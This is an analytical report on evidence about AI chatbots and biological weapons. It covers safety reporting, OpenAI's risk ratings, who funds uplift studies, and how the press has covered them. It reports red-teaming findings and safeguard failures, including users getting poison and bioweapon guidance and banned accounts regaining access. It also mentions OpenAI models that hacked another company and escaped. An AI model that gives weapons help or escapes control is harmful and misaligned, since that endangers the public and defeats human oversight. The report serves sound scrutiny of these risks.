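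xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report at all. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could confirm that the report was missing. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5 card, published on 7 August, included tests by SecureBio in which Grok 4 scored 45.8% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. GPT-5's reasoning version scored 46.0% and o3 scored 44.8%. OpenAI was treating its own model as potentially dangerous at that level of skill, while xAI had published nothing about Grok 4, which did about as well.

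When a report is late, outsiders can't examine the tests while the decision to release the model could still change. The delay isn't evidence of bad results, since a small team may be behind with its paperwork.

### The Wall Street Journal's investigation

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that the newspaper's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and weapons researchers.

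According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk and that employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. Employees said some users got step-by-step guides that a high school biology student could follow. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because refusals could block health researchers.

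Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's unnamed sources. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report them to the authorities. No federal law required it to, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026).

OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it tests them before release. It also said it can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information, and that it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible real-world danger.

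The South Korean news report *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술* (이, 2026) adds that some users got more detailed answers than others, and that the number who got detailed answers is not public. Without that number, readers can't tell how often the safeguards failed. To use invented figures, if 500 people asked and five got usable instructions, the safeguards failed 1% of the time, but if 50 did, the rate was 10%. It is also unclear how many users meant harm and how many were testing the chatbot. One reportedly suggested using a toxin on family members, and OpenAI alone judges whether messages like that are a credible danger.

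The experts judged how accurate the answers were. Their verdict doesn't establish uplift, because the published accounts describe no comparison with what the same users could have found online or in books. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots.

OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card that the model with safeguards had refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests. But it also gave some warning that the safeguards were imperfect, citing a finding by Microsoft's testers that persistent, tailored attempts might occasionally succeed, usually producing material of only moderate severity. The material users obtained after release sounds considerably worse, as the employees describe it.

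When NTI praised OpenAI's precautions for ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it asked how quickly the company could detect and stop misuse. OpenAI could have answered in part by publishing how many biological conversations it had flagged and how many included a harmful answer. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) includes similar early findings from real use about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but none about biological requests.

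### Did OpenAI lower GPT-5's rating?

The Decoder writes that, according to the Journal, OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the autumn of 2025. The Decoder's article doesn't give the new rating or a reason for the change.

OpenAI's public documents show no such change. In the August card, OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as "High" in biology and chemistry. High is the second-highest level on the company's scale, below "Critical" (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). On 12 November, OpenAI wrote in the addendum that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" and to apply the same safeguards. In September 2026, the GPT-5 card still had its original precautionary wording, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents.

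These documents don't rule out an internal change, because the card describes GPT-5 at launch and the addendum covers its successor, GPT-5.1. OpenAI could have lowered a rating that it used only internally, or lowered GPT-5's official rating and restored the higher one for GPT-5.1.

Better safeguards are one possible innocent explanation. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, High describes what a model can do, and a model at that level must have safeguards before release. Better safeguards don't make the underlying model less capable, so they wouldn't justify lowering this rating, but they could justify lowering a separate rating of the remaining risk. OpenAI blurred the two when it wrote of "High capability" in August and "High risk" in November.

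In one recent case, the public did learn about an unflattering result. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests that SecureBio began on 26 October 2026. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading checks on DNA orders. Versions with the full safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio published the finding on 2 December, two weeks after the model's release.

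OpenAI might also have re-examined the test results. It never had firm evidence that GPT-5 met the definition of High, and it wrote that it chose the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates. SecureBio found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, which OpenAI had not rated High.

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 (reasoning version) | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% |
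| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% |

Someone who saw these scores could have argued in good faith for a lower rating. A change of test could also have made the models look weaker. For GPT-5, OpenAI adopted SecureBio's stricter format for the virology test, which lowers scores. But it rated GPT-5 High in the same card, so the switch alone can't explain a change in the autumn.

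None of these explanations comes from OpenAI. The Journal's account may accurately describe an internal decision, but the public evidence supports only the claim that OpenAI kept the High rating and its safeguards for the next model. OpenAI would settle most of the dispute by publishing the date of any change, the old and new ratings, and a one-sentence reason, none of which would help an attacker.

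### Why one company faces both charges

Critics can accuse OpenAI of both hype and understatement because it writes for different audiences. In June 2025, OpenAI told the public that it expected coming models to reach the High level in biology. In September 2026, its chief scientist warned about bioweapons in the same week that GPT-6 Astra went on sale, and Ehsan (2026) pointed out the contrast to investors in *OpenAI Scientist Warns of Bioweapons and Grid Attacks*. Such warnings are mostly about what AI could do in the wrong hands or in the future. In a system card, OpenAI has to explain why it is releasing a particular model now, so it emphasises the lack of evidence of danger and the strength of its safeguards.

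A developer's warning and its reassurance can both be true, because a model might be dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them. People who suspect hype tend to quote the warning, and people who suspect understatement tend to quote the reassurance. A company can also do both, for instance by exaggerating what a future model will do and playing down how often its current safeguards fail.

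OpenAI also chooses the standard for judging its own results. Its High rating is about help for novices, but none of its five main biology tests for GPT-5 included novices. It compared the models with experts instead, and its choice of expert score varied.

| OpenAI's test | Expert score for comparison | Models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Median expert, 22.1% | All above |
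| Fixing published protocols | Median expert, 42%; consensus of experts, 54% | All below both |
| Tacit knowledge | Expert at the 80th percentile, 63%; consensus, 80% | All between the two |
| Fixing unpublished protocols | Expert at the 80th percentile, 36.4% | GPT-5 highest, one point above o3 |

The fifth test, a set of long questions about making biological threats, had no human comparison in the card. To its credit, OpenAI reported both that the models beat most experts on the tacit knowledge test and that they fell short of the experts' consensus. But it didn't say what combination of results would move a model into or out of the High category, so outsiders can't check whether it applied the rating consistently.

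OpenAI can change the rules as well. In April 2025 it announced that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar protections. It also stopped treating persuasion as a main risk category, a decision that one outside critic told Fortune (2025) "ignores context". The critic also called the whole framework an example of the technology industry's "hubris". When two of OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, outside experts thought the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's policy required it to pause development (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models...*). That dispute concerned autonomous hacking, but OpenAI interprets its biological thresholds in the same way.

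Pressure to release models on time can also lead to worse decisions about risk. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before models escaped, but the executives put the release schedule first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI later broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a possible argument for the move, that a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. Neither episode shows that OpenAI altered the results of a biological test.

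OpenAI has also made costly decisions that acknowledged danger in its models. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and explained why. Later that month it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. These decisions are evidence against a general policy of playing down danger. They are weaker evidence about GPT-5's biological rating, because OpenAI made them a year later, after its models had hacked another company and when the whole industry was watching.

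## Who pays for the research, and has funding shaped the results?

AI companies, governments and a few philanthropic funders pay for the main studies of AI and biological weapons. There is no good evidence that any of them changed a study's results. The best-known trial linked to the most criticised funder didn't produce the result critics would have predicted. There is somewhat better evidence that funding has influenced which questions researchers ask.

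### Where the money comes from

Critics mention Open Philanthropy more than any other funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and its grantees include SecureBio, GovAI and RAND. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

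Researchers differ in how much they disclose about their funding. Hong and colleagues name the Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity grant-maker Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation as funders of the mid-2025 laboratory trial. In the final report on its attack-planning study, RAND (2024) credits only "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" and doesn't name the supporters.

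Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in the spring of 2023, including $10 million for biosecurity, as Politico reported that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend it. Some of that money may have paid for the study, but outsiders can't tell.

RAND has since published more about its donors. Its *How We're Funded* page, updated in October 2026, reports revenue of $469.7 million, about three-quarters of it from governments and less than 1% from private companies. The donors include a trust acting on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. But figures for the whole organisation understate how much donors matter to its AI research. RAND says much of the work at its AI centre is "independently initiated and supported by donors".

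| Study | Who paid for it or ran it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Researchers linked to SecureBio, an Open Philanthropy grantee | Warning about future open-weight models; no control group |
| RAND, 2024 | Unnamed donors and RAND's own income | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | "At most a mild uplift" |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | A US national laboratory | Too few people to tell |
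| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | No significant difference |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly staff of Scale AI and SecureBio | Large uplift on computer-based tasks |
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026 | Reflection, the model's developer | No material uplift claimed |

The early studies had different sponsors but were not fully independent of one another. Peppin and colleagues point out that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, took part in the RAND and OpenAI trials and in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3. Gryphon helped design the RAND study and supplied 18 of the 45 people who posed as attackers. A weakness in its methods could therefore have affected all three.

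### Did a funder buy weak science?

The critic who checked GovAI's citations in 2023 made the most serious charge against Open Philanthropy, which was that it had supported both GovAI's policy paper and much of the research behind it. By the critic's count, Open Philanthropy had given at least $5 million to GovAI, about $1.4 million to SecureBio, and $77,000 to Jonas Sandbrink, who wrote one of the cited papers.

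The critic considered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have wanted an honest answer but funded researchers who failed to include a control group, and policy writers then exaggerated the findings. Or it might have wanted, and got, studies to cite in support of restricting open models, a policy it already favoured.

The critic's best argument is that an experiment without a control group could reassure readers only if the chatbot turned out to be useless. That holds whichever explanation is right. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar complaint to Politico, in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, about a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding. She said the material was easy to find with Google.

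That criticism of the experiments is sound, but it isn't evidence that the funder asked for weak experiments. One author said the hackathon team itself chose to leave out a search-only group. A researcher at another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy replied to the audit that they could recall only one project in a year and a half that the funder had asked for. Another reader noted that Open Philanthropy had also supported research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk, which would be odd if it wanted only evidence for restrictions.

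A SecureBio employee disclosed the organisation's funding and added that some researchers had based their views partly on information too dangerous to publish. The critic replied that anyone asking for laws based on secret evidence has to be above reproach in reasoning and funding, and should pay trusted opponents to work with them.

### RAND's part in US policy

Politico extended the criticism from research to government staff. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board.

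Raji feared that experts with this funding would push for licences that only a few large companies could obtain. Tim Stretton, who directs a congressional oversight project, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it was wrong to suspect a profit motive. Its spokesman argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies more than small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that he transferred his stake, worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025. He can no longer profit personally from that stake, but his charity will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

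In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summarised Politico's report as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong for the fellowships, because Horizon listed the fellows on its website. David Skaggs, who used to chair the board of a congressional ethics office, objected more narrowly that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the connection to Open Philanthropy.

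Politico's evidence of secrecy at RAND was stronger. In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first grant that year, the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed members of a network of policy groups a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the plan wasn't final.

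That December, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts for President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Some RAND employees worried that the organisation was being used to put its funder's ideas into policy, according to *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), an interview with the Politico reporter. RAND's spokesman said it has strict rules against funders influencing its analysis, and that the grants did not affect its recommendations.

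The senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) repeated the allegations in a letter demanding records from RAND. The letter relies on Politico's reporting for much of its account of the order and is a weaker source than that reporting. In it, the senator also accuses RAND of helping the government censor social media and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies".

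None of this shows that anyone altered a study. According to RAND's acknowledgements, Alstott oversaw the portfolio that included the attack-planning trial. He had warned senators in September 2023 about the danger of AI for biosecurity, yet the trial found no significant effect.

RAND published that result in January 2024, after both Alstott's testimony and the executive order. The report reprints a chatbot conversation dated 22 September, three days after he testified, so the exercise was still under way and he couldn't have told senators how it came out. Policymakers heard the warning first because RAND was giving advice before it had finished its research, so the later publication date doesn't show that it held back an unwelcome finding.

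### Experts with clients

Some of the scientists who warn the public have also worked with AI companies. David Relman tested an unreleased chatbot for a developer, and Kevin Esvelt has worked with Anthropic on evaluations. Both took their concerns to The New York Times. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, tests OpenAI's models before release.

Consulting for AI companies gives biosecurity experts access that few outsiders have. It also gives them conflicting incentives, since public concern increases demand for their expertise, while a company preparing to release a model would prefer to hear that the model is safe. It is therefore hard to say which way the income would bias them.

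Relman complained that his client's safeguards were insufficient, which someone trying to please a client would be unlikely to say. His confidentiality agreement is a bigger problem than his possible motives. Esvelt named the models he had used, and Anthropic, a developer he had worked with, was one of the companies that responded, so he doesn't seem to have spared it. Newspapers can help readers judge such warnings by reporting who paid the expert and what the expert's contract forbids them to say.

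### The sceptics have interests too

Companies that release open-weight models, and their investors, benefit when people believe that chatbots add little to biological risk, so the same test should apply to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the review that found popular concerns unsupported. Four of its 13 authors worked for AI companies, three at Cohere (including the first and last authors) and one at Mistral. The other nine came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation.

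Peppin and colleagues recommend directing attention to models built for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models". They also criticise rules based on the amount of computing power used to train a model. Both positions would suit companies that sell general-purpose models. The first page lists the authors' affiliations, but the acknowledgements name no funder. According to a footnote, the review is unrelated to two authors' involvement in the European Union's code of practice for AI.

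These interests are a reason to check the review carefully, but they don't show that its arguments are wrong. Its recommendation to study every stage of an attack is sensible no matter who makes it. Its claim that chatbots did not meaningfully increase risk was too strong for the evidence, but people with very different sympathies made the same mistake. One writer on a forum for effective altruism, the philanthropic movement Open Philanthropy is aligned with, announced that RAND had found "no effect".

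Reflection's report on its Beam model is a clearer example of a conclusion that favours its funder. The company used a 20-person comparison to conclude that its model gave novices no material uplift, but the comparison couldn't support that claim. The error is consistent with bias, but also with an ordinary misreading of a null result.

### What the null results rule out

RAND's 2024 result suggests that Open Philanthropy's money does not reliably produce alarming findings. The laboratory trial did not find large uplift, though such a finding might have helped Sentinel Bio argue for more biosecurity spending. The trial's organisers had a similar incentive, because Active Site ended its public summary by inviting funders to support further assessments. Both studies are evidence against the crudest kind of bias, in which funders dictate results or block the ones they dislike.

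The laboratory trial is weaker evidence about whether the Frontier Model Forum biased the research. The Forum's member companies might welcome a finding that their models are safe, or one that supports strict rules for their rivals, so the trial's result alone can't show whether industry bias shaped it.

Even if every researcher is honest, a funder can mislead the public by choosing which results to promote. If ten trials tested a useless chatbot, one might well find statistically significant uplift by chance, and a funder could publicize only that one. A company that wants reassurance can even more easily pay for a trial too small to detect a real effect.

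There is little sign that RAND's trial was neglected because its result was null. RAND promoted the result, and a writer on the effective altruism forum shared it partly because they had passed on earlier warnings and thought the negative result deserved attention too. But nobody outside the funders and developers knows how many trials have gone unpublished.

Funders can also influence research by choosing its questions. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, told Politico that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed researchers to focus on global catastrophes to win future Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016, and that none of its work was directed at existential threats.

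According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, two biosecurity researchers who had seen little or no evidence of a significant AI risk asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation from groups that funded their organisations. Another anonymous researcher complained that Washington had "skipped entirely over the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'"

Outsiders can't check anonymous accounts, and Connell's former employer disputes hers. Still, people may keep quiet about their doubts for fear of losing a grant, even if the funder has never threatened anyone. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said it was a mistake to see the focus on catastrophes as a dismissal of other research. He added that before COVID, people had called the organization's work on pandemics speculative.

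The complaint that nobody asks whether there is a risk was fairer in 2023 than it is now, since later trials have tested for one. It is still fair to complain that the main uplift trials measure how much chatbots might help an attacker, but not how much the same models might help people detect outbreaks or develop treatments. A government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know both.

### Which safeguards the studies used

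Hong and colleagues took the most precautions. They registered their main outcome in advance, and their full analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. The statistician who assigned participants used a public source of random numbers, and the researchers published their code. These steps make it hard for a funder, or a researcher hoping for a particular finding, to change the result afterwards.

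Their arrangements were less strict about who could influence the study from the start. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication. The board also included Kathleen Vogel, who doubts that AI is an imminent bioweapons threat. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers declared no competing interests, but they thanked staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models they tested, for help with design and operations. Those thanked at Anthropic included Anjali Gopal, lead author of the 2023 hackathon study.

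Zhang and colleagues withheld most of the answers and all the results from the team members collecting data from participants. RAND published its scores, so readers can redo the main calculation. It also named its three peer reviewers, although one worked at RAND and another was an adjunct researcher there.

A funder can still choose a convenient question at the beginning, even if researchers register an analysis plan that stops them from changing it later. A public register of all uplift trials, listing each trial's funder and main question before it starts, would make those choices visible. It would also show which completed trials had no published results.

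## How have news organisations reported the studies?

News organisations have usually reported the evidence accurately somewhere in their articles, but many headlines claimed more than the evidence could support. They also gave controlled trials less attention than alarming chatbot conversations and test scores, and other websites tended to leave out the best trials when they shortened a story.

These conclusions come from selected examples, and nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how the press covers AI and biological weapons, so it isn't clear how common each problem is. The closest studies are about AI in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage used more warning language after ChatGPT came out. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the press tends to emphasise social, economic and environmental risks,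 and that this emphasis varies by country and, in the United States, by the outlet's politics.

The table below compares six pieces. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* and DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) both covered OpenAI's GPT-4 trial. In April 2025, TIME covered the virology test in Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. The New York Times published its investigation of chatbot transcripts on 29 April 2026, and The Economist published *Bio hazards* in May. The New York Times published Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that September.

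| Piece | Impression from the headline | Evidence behind it | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | ChatGPT is probably safe | Small gains in written answers, not significant after correction | How large an effect the trial could have missed |
| DailyAI | GPT-4 might help make a weapon | The same trial | The scores |
| Chow | AI beats virologists at laboratory work | 43.8% against 22.1% on written questions | Nobody took the test with a model's help |
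| The New York Times | Chatbots explain how to make weapons | More than a dozen chats supplied by scientists | Any comparison with a search engine |
| *Bio hazards* | AI could enable bioterrorism | A laboratory trial and a written test | What novices scored on the written test without chatbots |
| Volz | Anthropic stopped possible weapons work | Five cases of research with possible military uses | Anthropic's filters let much of the work through |

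### Two headlines for one trial

The articles by Gizmodo and DailyAI were more accurate than their headlines and, if anything, opposite in tone. Gizmodo mocked OpenAI's reassurance, asking what a few percentage points mattered if humanity ended. DailyAI concluded that "we probably don't need to worry too much".

Gizmodo reported that GPT-4 gave experts an "8.8% increase in accuracy in creating a bioweapon". The gain was 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, which isn't the same as an 8.8% improvement. If the experts without GPT-4 had averaged 5 points, for example, the improvement would have been about 18%. Participants were also graded only on written answers, as Gizmodo acknowledged later in the article. Gizmodo implied that all participants with GPT-4 had the research version, when only the experts did.

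DailyAI got that last point right but printed no scores, so its readers couldn't judge how large the "slight edge" it described was. Both outlets reported that the results weren't statistically significant. Neither mentioned that this was partly due to a statistical correction, or explained that a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect.

### An exclusive about a written test

The words "in the Lab" in TIME's headline are misleading, because the study used a written test and involved no laboratory work. Chow described the questions correctly and gave both average scores, which are more informative than the 94% figure. But he then considered what would follow if models were "as capable in wet lab settings as the study finds", although the study did not show how capable models are in those settings.

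The researchers had shared the study exclusively with TIME. Chow quoted one of its authors, the director of one of the organisations behind it, and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and wanted mandatory testing of new models. He also printed the companies' responses. None of the people he quoted questioned whether a high score would carry over to laboratory work. Exclusives can make such criticism less likely to appear, since few potential critics have read the study yet.

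*The AI doctor will see you now* (Bunz and Braghieri, 2022), a study of 365 articles about medical AI, found that they tended to present AI as outperforming human experts. TIME's headline fits that pattern, though the study it reported did find that AI outperformed experts.

### The New York Times transcripts

The New York Times based its investigation on more than a dozen chats shared by scientists, some of whom AI companies had hired to test their products. The chats covered obtaining biological material, harming people or livestock, and avoiding detection. One scientist, who asked not to be named, had received 8,000 words of instructions. He said they weren't entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent.

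The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai, compared making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together. He doubted that an amateur could do it, but he was concerned about experienced people using AI. The article doesn't report how many of the seven thought the chats were dangerous. Kuhn and Palacios were worried about skilled people, whom the laboratory trials haven't tested.

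All three companies denied that the chats contained enough detail to cause harm. Google said its own biologists had found only harmless, public information in the chats with an older Gemini model, and that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. The newspaper also reported sceptics' general argument that chatbots repeat what is already online and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. It disclosed that it was suing OpenAI and that Kevin Esvelt, who supplied many of the chats, had consulted for OpenAI and Anthropic.

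Transcripts like these are good evidence about safeguards. If a model answers a question its developer wants it to refuse, the safeguard failed, and showing that doesn't require a control group.

The chats are much weaker evidence of uplift because, as is usual in expert red-teaming, most of the users knew what to ask and there was no control group. The scientists also chose which chats to share, and a dozen alarming ones could have come from 20 attempts or from 2,000. The companies' reply that the information was already public doesn't rule out uplift, because a chatbot may make public information easier to find and combine. An uplift trial using the same questions could have tested both sides' claims.

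The newspaper mentioned research with control groups in one sentence late in the article. It reported that some research, "including a study backed by AI companies", had found that chatbots could help novices learn certain laboratory skills but weren't particularly helpful for the range of tasks needed to make a virus. That study is almost certainly the trial by Hong and colleagues, published ten weeks earlier, which compared people with and without a chatbot's help. The summary is reasonable, although it makes the null result sound firmer than it is, given that only nine participants finished. It also leaves out the trial's name, its numbers and the date of the models. The article did include the virology test's 94% figure and the comment that the test had "shocked the field", although nobody took that test with a chatbot's help.

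The article also included context that many later versions dropped. It noted that there had been only a few dozen fairly small biological attacks since 1970, and that most experts considered a major catastrophe unlikely. It also described a real case in which Indian police arrested a doctor accused of plotting an attack. An investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches, but this doesn't show that the chatbots helped him more than ordinary searching would have.

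### The Economist and the missing 5%

*Bio hazards* contains much more about the laboratory trial, including Active Site's name and the number of people who finished in each group. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the magazine that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. Righetti argued that people shouldn't dismiss the fact that any novices had succeeded. The magazine also reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Like the newspaper, it didn't explain that a trial with so few finishers can rule out very little.

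More surprisingly, the article's account of the virology test does not mention that novices without chatbots scored only about 5%, which is the best evidence that chatbots helped the novices who had them. It reports only that novices with chatbots scored 28% and virologists scored 22%. That comparison makes the novices look better than the experts, who had much less time.

The article does explain that some evidence may never exist, because making components of a real weapon to prove that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

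### When caution becomes a finding

Some researchers have complained that reporters treat a company's cautious rating as proof of danger. In an article republished by ZME Science, David Heslop and Joel Keep, who study biosecurity, wrote that after OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk in 2024, the media quickly reported that the model "meaningfully contributed" to the risk of weapons. In their reading, OpenAI's system card described more trivial help, such as navigating a public genetic database faster.

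Heslop and Keep were right that a rating isn't a measured effect. But "trivial" is also too strong, because OpenAI had relied on tests that couldn't rule out more serious help. The evidence better supported Heslop and Keep's statement that nobody yet knew whether AI made a tangible difference to untrained people.

*Bio hazards* distinguished possible danger from proven danger when it described the stricter safeguards of 2025. It wrote that the companies "could no longer rule out" that their models would help people with little scientific background, which is hardly longer than calling the models dangerous.

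### How the transcripts story changed

Many readers saw The New York Times investigation in shorter versions on other websites. All four versions compared here left out the laboratory trial, perhaps because the original mentioned it without giving its name or any figures.

- Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) cut the story to two paragraphs. It kept the virology test but not the statement that a major catastrophe remains unlikely.
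- Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* was much longer and kept that statement, the sceptics and the companies' replies.
- In Futurism, Wilkins's *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack* called the instructions "viable", which nobody had tested. Wilkins also presented OpenAI's reply about one chat as a comment on expert testing in general.
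- StrategyPage's *Chatbots Do Biological Warfare* (2026) turned more than a dozen chats into transcripts from "more than a dozen experts". It also reworded a quotation from David Relman.

Stories can also become more reassuring when retold. A page on AI Directory claimed there was no credible public evidence that scientists had shared such transcripts with the newspaper.

The laboratory trial also got a misleading rewrite, Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*. The headline gave the chatbot group's result for growing cells but left out the internet-only group's 55%.

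Press reports also go into a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD uses AI to summarise the reports and sort them into incidents, in which AI has led to harm, and hazards, in which it could do so. Each entry carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

The OECD monitor's entry on the transcripts, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, classes the story as an incident. It cites the arrest in India as a sign of "realized harm" and lists death and injury among the types of harm, although the newspaper had reported neither. It doesn't mention the sceptics or the trial. A July entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*, covers reports about ChatGPT users who had asked about weapons and poisons. It also classes them as an incident, on the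 grounds that users could "potentially" act on the answers, which describes a hazard rather than an incident. Anyone who uses the database to count cases of harm from AI would count both entries.

### Had Anthropic caught a weapons programme?

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic said three involved research on viruses, including a grant application for work at a military institute that could have made a virus more harmful. The other two involved toxins and had largely medical aims. All five had possible peaceful uses, and Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

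Some coverage kept that uncertainty. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, Ortutay (2026) wrote of research that "could have led to biological weapons". In the Axios article *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that the cases were "evidence not of the imminence" of biological threats.

Other outlets did not make clear that the weapons work was only a possibility. The headline of Barmann (2026), *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, omitted the word "possible". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presented weapons work as fact at the top and quoted Anthropic's disclaimer about intent in the last paragraph. The Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop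 biological weapons* that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic had not claimed. The columnist Mike Elgan made the strongest claim, in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026).

Even careful reporters used the word "blocked", which made Anthropic's safeguards sound more effective than they were. Its filters did stop the grant application for the military institute, but the people behind that account regained access within days of the ban, and Claude later helped edit the group's research. In another case, Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The filters also blocked little of the work on the two toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts, but in several cases only after the researchers had received substantial help.

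McPhillips wrote for CNN that Anthropic had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity" in a 30-day period, but Anthropic had said that most of the 35 were ordinary civilian science. Amid the coverage of biology, McPhillips also quoted the claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which comes from Anthropic's section on hacking.

Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who had reviewed the report before its release, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious and said the company didn't know whether anyone had meant to weaponise the research.

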